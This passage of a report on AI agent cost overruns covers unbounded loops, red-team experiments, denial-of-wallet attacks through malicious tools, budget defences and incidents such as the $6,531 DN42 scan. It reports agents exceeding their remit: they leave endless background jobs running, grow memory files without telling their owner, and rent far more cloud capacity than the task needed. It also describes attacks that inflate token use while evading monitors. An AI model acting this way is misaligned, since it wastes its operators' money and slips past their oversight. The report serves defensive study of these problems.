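An outer loop can also be unbounded even when the inner loop has a limit. Suppose a writing agent is limited to ten turns, and an evaluator then checks the draft and restarts the agent if the draft isn't good enough. Each restart resets the turn count, so after 50 drafts the agent may have taken 500 turns without exceeding its limit. Hou and colleagues therefore count a turn limit on the inner agent as a bound only if it also limits the evaluator's cycle.

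Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, work out the mathematics for a similar case. In their system, each step of a workflow has a maximum number of attempts, and a step that fails can send the work back to an earlier one for repair. A repair restores the attempts of the steps it restarts. If every step has its own repair budget, two steps can send work back and forth for ever "with both counters showing credit". The solution is one repair budget, R, for the whole workflow. If step i may make mᵢ attempts, the total can never exceed

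(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

With three steps, five attempts per step and two repairs, the maximum is 45 attempts. The proof works because replenishing the attempts always uses up a repair, and repairs cannot be replenished.

Liu (2026) proves a simpler bound in *$\lambda_A$*: a single agent costs at most the number of steps times the price of its most expensive call. An agent that takes 20 steps and makes one one-cent call per step costs at most 20 cents. The proof assumes that every call ends. NVIDIA's loop violates this assumption because what looks like one step from outside may contain thousands of model calls.

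People can also declare a limit that nothing enforces. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six such cases in their own work, including one in the assumptions of a proof. Anyone who read only the declarations would have thought the limits were in place.

### How to read the figure of 0.7 per cent

The low rate partly reflects the frameworks' defaults. A project that relies on the default limit of ten turns in OpenAI's kit counts as protected even if its developer never thought about limits, and so does a project with a very loose limit, such as the 1,000 steps in LangChain's sample code. The 0.7 per cent therefore covers only projects with a confirmed loop that nothing in the code would stop. The share with limits too high to prevent an expensive failure could be much larger.

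The scanner also missed some loops. Hou and colleagues checked 239 places that Codex or a direct search with GPT-5.5 had flagged but the scanner had not, and confirmed seven more failures. They looked only in the 264 projects where the scanner had found a candidate. If 1 per cent of the other 6,285 projects contained a missed failure, that would add 63 projects, more than the 47 they found.

The scanner also misses a good deal of agent software, because it reads only Python and covers eight frameworks. Anthropic's Agent SDK, which has no turn limit by default, isn't one of them. Chen and colleagues studied 255 bug reports in which the failure depended on how the model behaved, and 33 of these described retry loops. Codex and Gemini-CLI accounted for 29 of the 33, and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI for the other four. A scan of projects built on Python frameworks would not cover Codex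 or Gemini-CLI.

Error handling may explain part of this difference. When a model gives a tool unsuitable input, Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model so that it can try again. LangChain often raises an error that ends the run, which loses the work but stops the spending. Among the reports about such input, 13 of 29 for Gemini-CLI described a retry loop, while 11 of 12 for LangChain described a crash. These counts don't measure how often loops occur in normal use, because Chen and colleagues selected reports that had attracted comments or a proposed fix.

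Hou and colleagues also excluded loops whose lack of progress can't be detected by scanning the code. For example, an agent might run up a large bill by repeatedly rewording the same paragraph, or searching for a document that doesn't exist, inside an ordinary loop with a high limit.

A server timeout, a gateway budget or a prepaid balance might stop a confirmed loop, but these controls are often outside the published code. The rate also counts every project equally, although a project with one star may have no users and many companies may build on NVIDIA's blueprint. The rate is therefore a poor measure of the share of agents in use that could run without end.

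Liu's study of configuration files found a much higher figure. Of 835 files from 17 repositories, 88 (10.5 per cent) specified no way for the agent to stop and used no framework known to provide one. Another 95 relied on a step limit alone. Liu counts this as a weakness because the agent may stop before it has finished, but a step limit does cap the cost.

However, a configuration file may omit a limit that the project sets elsewhere. Liu estimates that fewer than 5 per cent of the 88 are false alarms, but a hand check of 50 errors of various kinds found 23 where the code or environment supplied the missing setting. When Liu's tool also read the accompanying Python code, all but one of these false alarms disappeared. Hou and colleagues' figure is probably too low for agent software in general, and Liu's is probably too high.

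Neither study asked developers why they had set no limit. For the loops in LiteRAG and NVIDIA's blueprint, oversight is a more plausible explanation than the value of finished work. That value is a good reason to give an agent a large budget, but a hundredth identical retry is unlikely to succeed if the first 99 have failed. LangChain's *Build a Customer Support Bot*, a LangGraph tutorial, contains almost the same loop as NVIDIA's blueprint, with the same message, "Respond with a real output." The identical wording suggests a common origin, though neither company says that NVIDIA copied the code. According to a comment in the tutorial, the code is for cases where the model "happens to return an empty response", so its author was evidently thinking of an occasional slip, not a persistent fault. A developer who starts from an example like this ends up with no limit without having decided against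 one.

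## Experiments on agents that loop or waste resources

Hou and colleagues found unbounded loops by reading code, so they could not measure what the loops would consume. In 2026 several other groups ran live agents and deliberately got them to keep talking to each other, start programs that never end, or use many times the tokens that a task needed. The most expensive session cost only $3.40, partly because the researchers kept their tests short. Some groups also tested resource limits, which reduced the waste but often stopped useful work as well.

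### A conversation that lasted nine days

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes the longest loop. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. It had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, a command shell and files for keeping notes between conversations. Four of the agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

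The work on loops began with a false alarm. Two agents kept answering each other until their owner panicked and took one of them down. A person had been stepping in every few messages to get them to write more, so there was no infinite loop. Even the owner, who was close to the events, misjudged them, which is a reason for caution about second-hand stories of runaway agents.

The researchers then made four attempts to produce a real loop. In the first, one of them asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. In the second, every check altered the file being checked, so the task could never finish. Ash handed it to two background programs and ended its own part. In the third, Ash contacted an agent called Flux, which began responding to its own messages as if a second copy of itself had written them. That exchange ended after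 six minutes without outside help.

Only the fourth attempt produced a lasting conversation. A researcher who did not own the agents told each one to respond to whatever the other posted and to add a question. They exchanged messages for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and designed a protocol for coordinating agents that nobody had requested. The agents were following their instructions, and the fault was that the researcher's request set no end to the exchange. Because the researcher was not the one paying, the same request could be used as a denial-of-wallet attack.

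At $5 per million, the reported 60,000 tokens cost 30 cents, but the true bill was probably higher. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) measured ordinary requests to an OpenClaw agent and found that each used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, depending on the model. The reported total would therefore cover only one to five such requests, which seems far too few for nine days of conversation. It may count only the text of the messages and not the context that the agents reread each time. If so, and if the messages averaged 300 tokens, the agents sent about 200 of them. Even if each call read 61,000 tokens of context plus the whole conversation so far, the total would be about 18 million tokens, or $91. The agents waited for each other's messages, so this loop ran far more slowly than one that calls a model every few seconds.

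### Background programs and a full mailbox

In the second attempt, Ash started two programs, both infinite loops with no end condition, and reported that the setup was complete. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources among the problems, but left the two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. During the nine-day conversation, Flux also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

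A background program like this uses processor time and log space but no tokens, so a token budget does not limit it. A turn limit does not stop it either, because the run that started it has already ended. The owner would need to set limits on the machine itself or make every background job expire. Shapira and colleagues did not measure what the programs used, but a script that occasionally checks one file uses very little. Flux's scheduled job may also have done less than intended, because scheduled tasks often failed to start in the version of OpenClaw the agents first used.

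In a separate test, a researcher asked two agents to remember every conversation with her. Each kept a file about her that grew with every exchange, and neither told its owner about the storage it was using. She then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes, until the owner confirmed that the email server could take no more. Ten such attachments total about 100 megabytes, or half a per cent of an agent's 20-gigabyte disk, so email evidently had a much smaller storage limit. Because large attachments can fill a mailbox whether or not an agent reads it, the growing memory files are better evidence that the agents themselves wasted resources, although the report does not give the files' size.

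Shapira and colleagues state that they did not try to estimate failure rates. Their example proves that an agent in a realistic setting can start a program with no end condition. But the participants chose their requests to find failures, so one lasting conversation in four attempts doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary requests would lead to one.

Estimating how often agents loop would require a large sample of ordinary runs. Suppose one run in 1,000 loops, as in the earlier worked example. A test of 243 ordinary runs would then have a 78 per cent chance of containing no loops, and researchers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Experiments with agents are rarely that large, so a company's own logs are a more promising source for estimating the rate.

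### Scheduled wake-ups

An agent can also use resources steadily without looping. OpenClaw has a heartbeat feature that, by default, prompts each agent's model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and see whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed reply that OpenClaw hides from the user. An agent with nothing to do therefore makes 48 model calls a day.

The cost depends on how much context each call includes. An OpenClaw agent sends its instructions, notes and tool descriptions to the model with every call. Dong and Lu give the median input of an ordinary request for three models, and its cost at July 2026 list prices. The table assumes that a wake-up costs as much as one of those requests.

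| Model | Input tokens per request | Cost per request | 48 wake-ups | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | $0.0078 | $0.37 | $11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | $0.0193 | $0.93 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | $0.1869 | $8.97 | $269 |

These wake-up figures are estimates. An ordinary request may take several model calls, while an idle wake-up needs only one, and the prices leave out the discount for cached text. With cached tokens at a tenth of the full price, the Claude figure would fall to about $69 for 30 days if the cache lasted the half hour between calls. The cost can also be higher, because a heartbeat runs in the agent's main session and rereads whatever conversation is open there. If a 150,000-token conversation is left open, each heartbeat costs 45 cents at Claude Sonnet's list price of $3 per million input tokens, or $21.60 a day.

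For one agent, this costs about as much as a modest subscription. A company that gave 500 employees an agent on Claude Sonnet would pay about $135,000 a month at the table's rate before anyone gave an agent a task. Limits on individual runs would not help, because each wake-up is a short run that ends normally. Checking every two hours would cut the cost by three quarters. An ordinary program could also check for new email and call the model only when some had arrived, removing most of the idle calls.

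Wake-ups can also lead to larger costs, because an agent that finds something on its checklist may start work while nobody is watching. Dong and Lu switched off all such automatic triggers during their experiments to limit their bill.

### Attacks that multiply consumption

Attack experiments measure how much an agent consumes when someone tries to make it waste resources. In most of them, the attacker controls a tool or add-on that the agent uses, but has no access to the model or the victim's account. *Breaking Agents* (2025) pushed agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions, with a success rate above 80 per cent according to Shapira and colleagues. Tasks often failed as a result, which gave the user a sign that something was wrong. Several newer attacks do not affect the task's outcome. *OTora* (2026), for example, describes one that lengthens an agent's reasoning and tool use.

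Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the largest multiple in *Beyond Max Tokens*. They tested six models in an emulator, using a tool server that led the agent through a long series of wordy calls before returning the correct result. Output rose to between 66 and 658 times the normal amount. Depending on the model and the test set, the attack worked and the agent still solved the task in 76 to 96 per cent of cases, compared with 84 to 100 per cent solved without the attack. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560, and an unrelated workload on the same graphics chips ran at about half its normal speed, so the owner of the chips would lose capacity even with no bill for tokens.

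The factor of 658 is so high because Mistral Large normally used only 87 output tokens on those tasks, compared with 57,255 under attack. At an assumed $15 per million output tokens, the cost rose from about a tenth of a cent to 86 cents. The test settings also limited the increase. Zhou and colleagues allowed about six tool calls with at most 16,384 tokens per response, or roughly 98,000 tokens in total, and the attacks used between 57,000 and 90,000. By comparison, Overthink, a 2025 attack that works within a single response, raised one model's output by a factor of about 20 in their tests.

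Token use rose by smaller multiples in a complete OpenClaw installation with real models. Dong and Lu wrote a malicious add-on that made the agent complete needless verification before giving it a genuine answer. Across three levels of intensity, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 4 to 16 times the input tokens of an ordinary request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 4 to 5 times, and DeepSeek V4 Flash used just under 3 times. The attack had less effect on DeepSeek because it wrote a short program to do most of the pointless work. Eight of the nine combinations of model and intensity returned the right answer. In the ninth, Claude used about 310,000 input tokens, costing $1.01, and returned nothing useful. The multiples are approximate because they compare the attack with ordinary requests in general, not with the same task done without the add-on.

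*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies tool results that stay in the conversation and are billed again at every later call. In one small check, a tool returned 400 useless tokens once, and each of the next three calls was about 400 tokens longer than normal. When every result carried the padding, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The excess grows as in the formula for rereading history, with the attacker choosing the size of d.

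Zhang and colleagues' main test covered 243 runs on six families of models. Cost figures were available for 69 attack sessions in a slightly larger set that included a few more models. These sessions cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while nine normal sessions cost 1.4 cents on average and 2.5 cents at most. The average attack session therefore cost about 59 times as much, but the normal sessions used a different task. When the researchers kept the task the same and fixed the number of turns at four, the same basic attack raised the cost by only 25 to 31 per cent. Most of the extra cost therefore seems to come from keeping the agent going for more turns, which a limit on how long it can run would prevent.

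| Experiment | Setting | Increase | Did the task finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | emulator, six models | 66 to 658 times the output tokens | in 76 to 96% of cases, with the attack working |
| Dong and Lu | real OpenClaw, three models | 2.7 to 16.4 times the input tokens | in eight of nine combinations |
| Zhang and colleagues | six model families and a few others | about 59 times the average cost | in all eight runs of a separate small check |

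A company could easily absorb a loss of 82 cents, but one compromised tool may serve many agents. If a service used such a tool in 10,000 sessions a day, its daily bill would rise from $140 to $8,200 at these averages. Zhang and colleagues say they did not estimate how often such attacks occur.

Content filters gave little protection because the attack text looks like ordinary instructions from a tool. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, programs that monitor for unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost, but the attack used as much of the allowance as it could. High caps therefore suit accidental loops better than attacks. A cap of $100 on runs that normally cost $4 works well if one run in 1,000 loops, but an attacker who can reach every run could raise the whole bill 25-fold without any run exceeding the cap. Organisations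 also need a daily cap or a check for unusual growth to guard against this.

### Runtime limits on ordinary tasks

A limit also affects runs that nobody attacks, which are far more common. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) had agents write and revise code for 70 programming problems under two sets of rules. The first allowed up to six rounds with no token limit. The second allowed three rounds and 50,000 tokens, and told the agents how much of their budget remained. Under the second set, average use fell by 90 per cent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent, a difference of five problems, which is small enough to be due to chance.

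The token cap itself contributed nothing to this saving. The variance Ye and Tan report for the 70 limited runs is so low that none can have used more than about 30,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds, the information about the budget, or both. In the group without a token limit, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few very long runs probably accounted for much of the total.

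It is also uncertain whether the saving was worthwhile. At $5 per million tokens, the limits saved about 16 cents per problem, or $10.90 in all. If they caused the loss of five solutions, the saving outweighed that loss only if each solution was worth less than about $2.20.

In another of their tests, 24 agents without limits were asked to draft messages for a crisis. One got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything, while the agent that worked on the same case with limits finished. This is a rare example of a loop that no attacker caused. With only one failure in 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 21 per cent.

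In a third test, Ye and Tan's monitor halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens only after it had used 56,000. The monitor counts a call only after it ends, so it can overshoot, as Anthropic's kit can. Checking the budget before each call avoids this. In *Token Budgets* (2026), two systems, one of them Ye and Tan's, each refused all 30 over-budget calls before sending anything to the provider.

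Limits that stop attacks can still be too strict for normal work. A combination of limits on context size, growth, tool calls and cost stopped all 41 recorded attacks that Zhang and colleagues replayed against it. But in another test, its medium setting allowed only five tool-using turns in a row and interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs, which needed eight to 12 steps. A rule based on how fast the context was growing interrupted none of them.

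The cost limit caused similar problems. With a fixed cap of 10 cents, agents finished 13 of 24 jobs. When the cap could rise to 13 or 16 cents after a program verified their progress, they finished 22. The fixed cap interrupted nine jobs, each after nine of ten milestones, so the company would have paid for almost all of the work without receiving any of it. The second group had more money to spend, so the test does not show that the progress checks helped, but it does support the earlier point that a cap should be well above the expected cost.

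Deleting old tool results to save money did more harm than leaving them in. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents finished only two when the program deleted those results, but 10 with one provider and 11 with another when it replaced them with short summaries. On a different set of tasks, keeping the full text cost 21 to 30 per cent more than summarising it, so summarising can save money without a large loss of useful work.

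Developers of tools and developers of agents may each expect the other to set the limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public projects that provide tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. Only 17 had any of the safeguards they looked for, and one limited cost. When they reported the problem to the maintainers of the protocol's Python software kit, the maintainers replied that the application running the agent should limit what goes back to the model.

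### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) describes the most elaborate limit so far. Its four-stage system puts a controlling program, the host, between the agent and everything that uses tokens.

1. The host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks, which the agent can't change or add to.
2. When a subtask becomes available, the host gives it a single token allowance, based on what similar tasks needed in earlier runs without attacks. Retrying or replanning does not renew the allowance.
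3. Before each model call, a gateway reserves enough tokens for the longest possible response. It refuses the call if the allowance is too small, and returns unused tokens afterwards.
4. If a subtask runs out or stops making progress, the host can restart it from the last verified state. All restarts share a reserve of 10 per cent of the task's total budget, with at most three attempts.

The host also checks the underlying records, such as an order database, to decide whether a subtask is complete, so an agent cannot get the next allowance just by reporting success. The restarts share one reserve, which avoids the fault that Bhardwaj and colleagues described, in which each repair restores another step's attempts.

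Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly in customer service, with two models. The comparison agent had the same subtasks but no token allowances. Without an attack, the limits made little difference. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both versions completed 76 per cent of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen under the strongest version of each attack. The fourth column shows the share of the attack's extra tokens that the system eliminated, where extra tokens are those above each version's use without an attack.

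| Attack | Tokens per task, without and with allowances | Saving | Extra tokens eliminated | Tasks completed, without and with allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 and about 211,000 | 76.9% | 96% | 3 points lower with allowances |
| Useless text that stays in the history | 274,700 and 212,800 | 22.5% | 65% | 57% and 43% |
| False error messages | 218,300 and 207,200 | 5.1% | 30% | 43% and 48% |

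The smallest savings were partly due to weak attacks. False errors added only 22 per cent to normal token use, so even a perfect defence could have saved no more than 18 per cent. The attack produced at most four errors per task, and both versions had a maximum number of steps and a 35-minute deadline. The unprotected agent would use far more tokens if a tool failed every time and the program had no limit on steps or time, but the experiment did not test that case.

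In the second row, the system used 22.5 per cent fewer tokens with the allowances, mainly because it completed fewer tasks. Dividing tokens by the share of completed tasks gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task without the allowances and 495,000 with them. Under false errors, however, tokens per completed task fell by about 15 per cent with the allowances.

Across all intensities of the three attacks, the system completed 55 to 64 per cent of tasks with restarts and 21 to 31 per cent without them. The restarts used less than 40 per cent of the reserve set aside for them. A hard limit that ends the run without restarting it would have limited resource use equally well but left most tasks unfinished.

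The system needs a lot of preparation. Chen and colleagues used 354 training tasks to set the allowances separately for each model and type of work, so a company that changed models would have to repeat the measurements. The guarantee on total use also holds only if no attacker has reached the host or the gateway and the provider enforces the maximum response length. Above all, the host needs a list of the subtasks in advance and records that prove when each is complete. A request to "improve this codebase" comes with neither, so an agent working on it would still need an ordinary cap on the whole run.

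## Incidents in which agents ran up bills

The most expensive session in the experiments cost $3.40, but people who ran agents on their own accounts have reported losses from a few hundred dollars to $47,000. Few of them published an invoice. The best-documented case is a bill of $6,531.30 from May 2026, and even that figure comes only from the person who owed the money. The most widely repeated story, in which four agents cost a company $47,000, gives weekly figures that add up to little more than half of the total.

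### The agent that tried to scan DN42

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members link their machines over private connections and practise the routing methods that internet providers use. On 9 May 2026 an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site where members register. The poster claimed to be "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join DN42 and create an index of the network. It asked an administrator to complete the registration, because its instructions did not let it write code in repositories. It set a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. Lan Tian's first-hand report, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), reproduces the request and the members' reactions, and later accounts rely on it.

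Members of the DN42 hobby network told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission. It then submitted its own registration and set up its equipment on AWS. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent rented five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 gigabytes of memory. It also repeatedly deployed the same template, a file from which AWS creates a set of resources. The operator had set no spending limit and did not have to approve what the agent rented. Cross thinks a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled the job.

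Five servers explain only a small part of the $6,531 bill. AWS charges roughly $2 an hour for a machine of that size, so five cost about $240 a day. The agent would have needed to run about 136 of them for 24 hours to reach the total with servers alone. Duplicate deployments probably account for much of the difference. Outgoing traffic may also have contributed, because AWS charges for it separately and DN42's members were trying to make the agent send more.

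Port scans, in which a program tries addresses to see which services respond, are fairly common on DN42, and many members don't object to them. But some feared that this agent was looking for machines to attack. Once it seemed to show malicious intent, according to Lan Tian, there was a "silent consensus" in the chat channel to waste its tokens and AWS resources. Members asked it for long calculations, gave it a nonsensical opt-out procedure and tried tarpits, which feed endless text to automated visitors. The agent even built a website that listed members' "Network Color and Happiness Level".

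One of the calculations was how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, the block that contains DN42's newer addresses. The block holds 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, so a full scan at a billion addresses a second would take about 42 billion billion years. Larger servers could not have made a full scan possible. The agent needed a list of the addresses in use, which a small machine can work through.

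The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours. Logan Kelly of Waxell, which sells spending controls for agents, quotes the operator's explanation: "the cost too high and much charges on card". About an hour later, the operator emailed DN42's mailing list to report the $6,531.30 bill and ask for donations. The operator also argued that a refund was due because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. According to Cross, AWS reduced the bill to $1,894.

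The amount is the operator's own report, and Kelly points out that outsiders can't check the original records because the pages require a login or are missing from the public archive. On the first day, one DN42 member thought the request did not read like an agent's and suspected a scam, but couldn't see what anyone would gain from it. The later appeal for donations suggests a possible motive. However, a hoaxer would have had to keep up the act for a whole day, including the website, so a real agent with a careless operator seems more likely.

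If the report is accurate, the loss had several causes, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed. The agent rented far more than it needed and the operator let it act freely, but the members also drove up the cost on purpose, which made the incident partly a denial-of-wallet attack. A token limit would not have switched off the servers. The only limit was apparently the expiry date of the AWS key, and a week at the same rate would have cost about $45,700. Because of AWS's billing delay, a budget alert might have arrived after the operator had stopped the agent. Limiting the agent to renting one or two small machines would have prevented most of the cost.

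### Four agents and $47,000

The $47,000 story began as a first-person post on the blogging site Medium in 2025. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces it to that post and to a November article by the news site Tech Startups. The newsletter article *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published the post. Most retellings don't name a company, but ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the incident to GetOnStack, which was then developing a product for deploying and monitoring groups of agents.

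ZenML warns readers that GetOnStack's account is promotional. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed republication by Data Party THU, keeps the first person and also ends by arguing for better infrastructure. Neither version includes an invoice or a log, and no formal post-mortem of the incident is known.

In ZenML's summary, four agents built with LangChain researched market data for users. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had a way to end the exchange. The system had no maximum number of iterations and no live cost monitoring. The loop ran unnoticed for 11 days. Model calls cost $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth, when the team found the loop and stopped it.

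Those four figures add up to $25,658. Even if the loop caused all of that spending, $21,342 of the reported total is unexplained. About eight more days at the fourth week's rate would account for the difference, but the team had supposedly stopped the loop by then. The total may include costs other than these model calls, or one of the figures may be wrong.

A bill of this size is at least possible. Spending $47,000 over 11 days comes to $178 an hour. At $5 per million input tokens, two agents would spend about that much if together they made one call every ten seconds and each call read about 100,000 tokens. A shared history that both agents keep adding to could reach that length within hours.

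The story changed as others retold it. According to Anhaia, the original post mentioned only "four LangChain agents", and Tech Startups divided them into research, analysis, verification and summary agents. Anhaia adds that the verifier kept asking for clarification of "section 3.2". Kelly calls the two agents "an Analyzer and a Verifier" and refers to a post-mortem. Hall, in *How to stop an AI agent from burning $47,000 in a loop*, writes that the system passed every health check. Carpenter (2026), in *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, describes the conversation as an "infinite retry loop", which is a different fault.

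The dates and amounts have changed too. Kelly and Carpenter date the loop to November 2025, the month Tech Startups wrote about it. But ZenML reports that the company spent six weeks building safeguards afterwards. If the first post already described that work, the loop ended by about mid-October.

The digital agency Pixelfield gives the costs in pounds and says the team discovered the loop on day 11 of the experiment, yet it also gives a cost for the fourth week. Its total of £40,000 is also too high, because $47,000 is about £36,000 at the exchange rate implied by its fourth-week figure. The versions also differ on whether the team learned of the loss from an invoice or a dashboard.

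A simple limit would have stopped the loop in any of these versions. Anhaia suggests a cap of $50 per conversation, which at the average rate would have ended it in about 17 minutes. Anhaia also proposes stopping an agent when it repeats a request exactly, but that check could miss this loop if the agents varied their wording.

ZenML also describes a less famous failure from the same account. Agents loaded an entire set of documentation with every request, so each request used 45,000 tokens instead of the expected 1,000, and the system cost $1,350 a day instead of $30. At that rate, the system would cost $47,000 in five weeks, even without a loop. A cap on steps would not catch this, since each agent might take only as many steps as planned.

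### Smaller losses and the limits that ended them

Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, publicly described how using an AI agent cost him $1,000 in a weekend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*). He was using the agent on a coding project, partly from his phone, and discovered the cost when he looked at his usage dashboard. He paid from a prepaid wallet, which would normally cap his spending, but he had set it to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. He had no spending limit, although many of his employees do and need approval to exceed theirs.

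Jenkins blames some of the cost on the agent's mistakes and some on his own habit of telling it "more of that" until the project had gone somewhere he didn't want. The weekend's bill therefore came from a mixture of failure and overuse rather than from an unattended loop, and no log separates the cost of the failures from the cost of the overuse. He has since moved simple tasks to cheaper models and installed a tool that makes the model reply in short, blunt sentences, which he estimates cuts token use by 70 per cent. Neither change limits his total spending, as a maximum number of refills per month would.

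In *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, a developer describes a system of four agents that moved files, processed configurations and trained models. The system normally used about 100 million input tokens on a heavy day. On 24 May 2026 the dashboard showed 262 million, and by the next morning the system had used another 134 million. Over about 15 hours it made 5,080 requests, averaging 79,000 input tokens and about 600 output tokens each. The input would have cost about $2,000 at $5 per million tokens, or closer to $200 if nearly all of it came from a cache. The developer saw the first day's total before the second night began, but evidently this was not enough to stop the heavy usage.

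Ben reports in *Agentic AI Is a Mess* that an agent ran up a $2,400 bill while extracting an address from a PDF file. The agent confused two field names, billing_address and address_billing, and looped. If the whole bill was for input tokens at $5 per million, the agent read 480 million tokens. Ben describes the bill as his own but also writes that he audited the system, so it is unclear who paid.

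The largest of these shorter incidents is also the hardest to trace. freeCodeCamp describes a "recursion loop" in Claude Code that cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. The wide range suggests that the figure is an estimate, not a billed amount. At $5 per million tokens, it would require between 640 million and two billion tokens an hour, equivalent to nine to 28 agents each reading 200,000 tokens every ten seconds. A program in which agents start further agents could do this, but the estimate is too rough to show how much such failures cost.

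Some losses stayed small because a limit existed, even if nobody had intended it as a safeguard. A comment in the developer discussion *The Hidden Cost of AI Agents* describes an agent that kept finding something to improve in its own work and redoing the task until it had used up its token budget, at a loss of $287. Without that budget, the bill would have been much larger. The commenter recommends a maximum number of revisions, with an earlier stop if the latest version is not measurably better than the one before. This would have saved part of the $287.

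An expired subscription had the same effect in *The Container That Forgot to Stop*. In March 2026, its author found an agent still running on a laptop and calling a model every ten minutes, two days after the subscription had lapsed. At that rate it would have made about 290 calls, all of which the provider refused. The agent's last status report, written before the calls began to fail, read "PROGRESS CONTINUOUS". With a prepaid wallet that refilled automatically, the agent could have kept spending until its owner remembered it was running.

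In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs chose its agent's limits in advance. It gave the agent unlimited tokens, a computer, a small app business, $250 in a bank account and a $100 payment card. The agent was told to grow the business as much as possible, an instruction with no natural stopping point. In 24 hours it made 1,129 tool calls and used 320.7 million prompt tokens. The app gained five users and no revenue, and the agent spent much of the day repeatedly searching for a way to reach customers.

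The reported loss was $447. The business's money fell by only $99.50, so tokens presumably made up most of the rest, at about $1.08 per million. The bank balance and the card limited what the agent could spend on other people's services, but only the length of the run limited its token use. A month at the same rate would have cost about $13,400.

### Large bills without a runaway agent

Articles about runaway agents often include bills that had other causes. InfoQ puts the DN42 incident next to the three-person agency's $14,000 Bedrock bill, under a headline about AI agents with cloud credentials. But attackers ran up the agency's bill using stolen static keys, which stay valid until somebody revokes them, and none of the agency's own agents had failed. The attackers spent money at about twice the average rate in the DN42 case.

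TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report about internal discussions at Amazon. The project used Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings. It is Amazon's most expensive known AI mistake, though it may not have involved an agent. It went 860 per cent over budget, nobody noticed the overspending for five months, and it failed. The budget must have been about $187,500. If spending was even over the five months, the project passed its budget after about 16 days.

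An auditing tool at Amazon caused another $541,000 in unexpected costs, and a project to speed up deliveries added $134,000 before staff noticed more than two weeks later. Senior engineers called the errors "catastrophically expensive" and said that similar mistakes in conventional software had been "trivially cheap". The report does not establish that any of these systems looped. An ordinary program could match authors to listings by calling a model once for every record, and this could run up a very large bill if there were many records and the calls were expensive.

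Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, argues that the cost controls AWS sells, such as caching, batch pricing and automatic routing to cheaper models, would have caught the overrun. These features would have made each call cheaper, but they don't stop a job or warn anyone about its total cost. Amazon's engineers are now working on automatic limits and faster tracking of spending, which address the problem more directly.

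Other large bills come from work that people wanted done. Tokita reports in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill* that OpenClaw's project used 603 billion tokens in one month, with 100 coding agents running at the same time. It made 7.6 million requests, so the average request used about 79,000 tokens. This is almost exactly the average in the overnight incident that alarmed the developer with four agents, so request size can't show whether an agent is doing useful work.

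A startup's bill of $10,000 a week also came from overuse. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, by the startup's founder, describes a colleague who shipped up to 30 code changes in a day. The company decided that the results weren't worth the price of another engineer, and within a couple of days it had cut its spending sharply while keeping most of the benefit. A company that overuses agents can make that choice once it looks at the figures, but an agent stuck in a loop produces no benefit to keep.

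### Which losses become public

Large losses are more likely to become public than small ones. *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, the newsletter article that names Kusireddy, contends that most teams "quietly absorb these losses". That is plausible, although nobody can count unreported losses. The small losses that become public mostly appear in obscure places. The $287 loop is in a comment on a developer discussion. A founder's account of agents at justcopy.ai that cost $200 in two hours appeared in a news feed alongside Cryptovka, in *AI Agent Incurs $6,531 AWS Bill While Attempting to Scan DN42 Network*.

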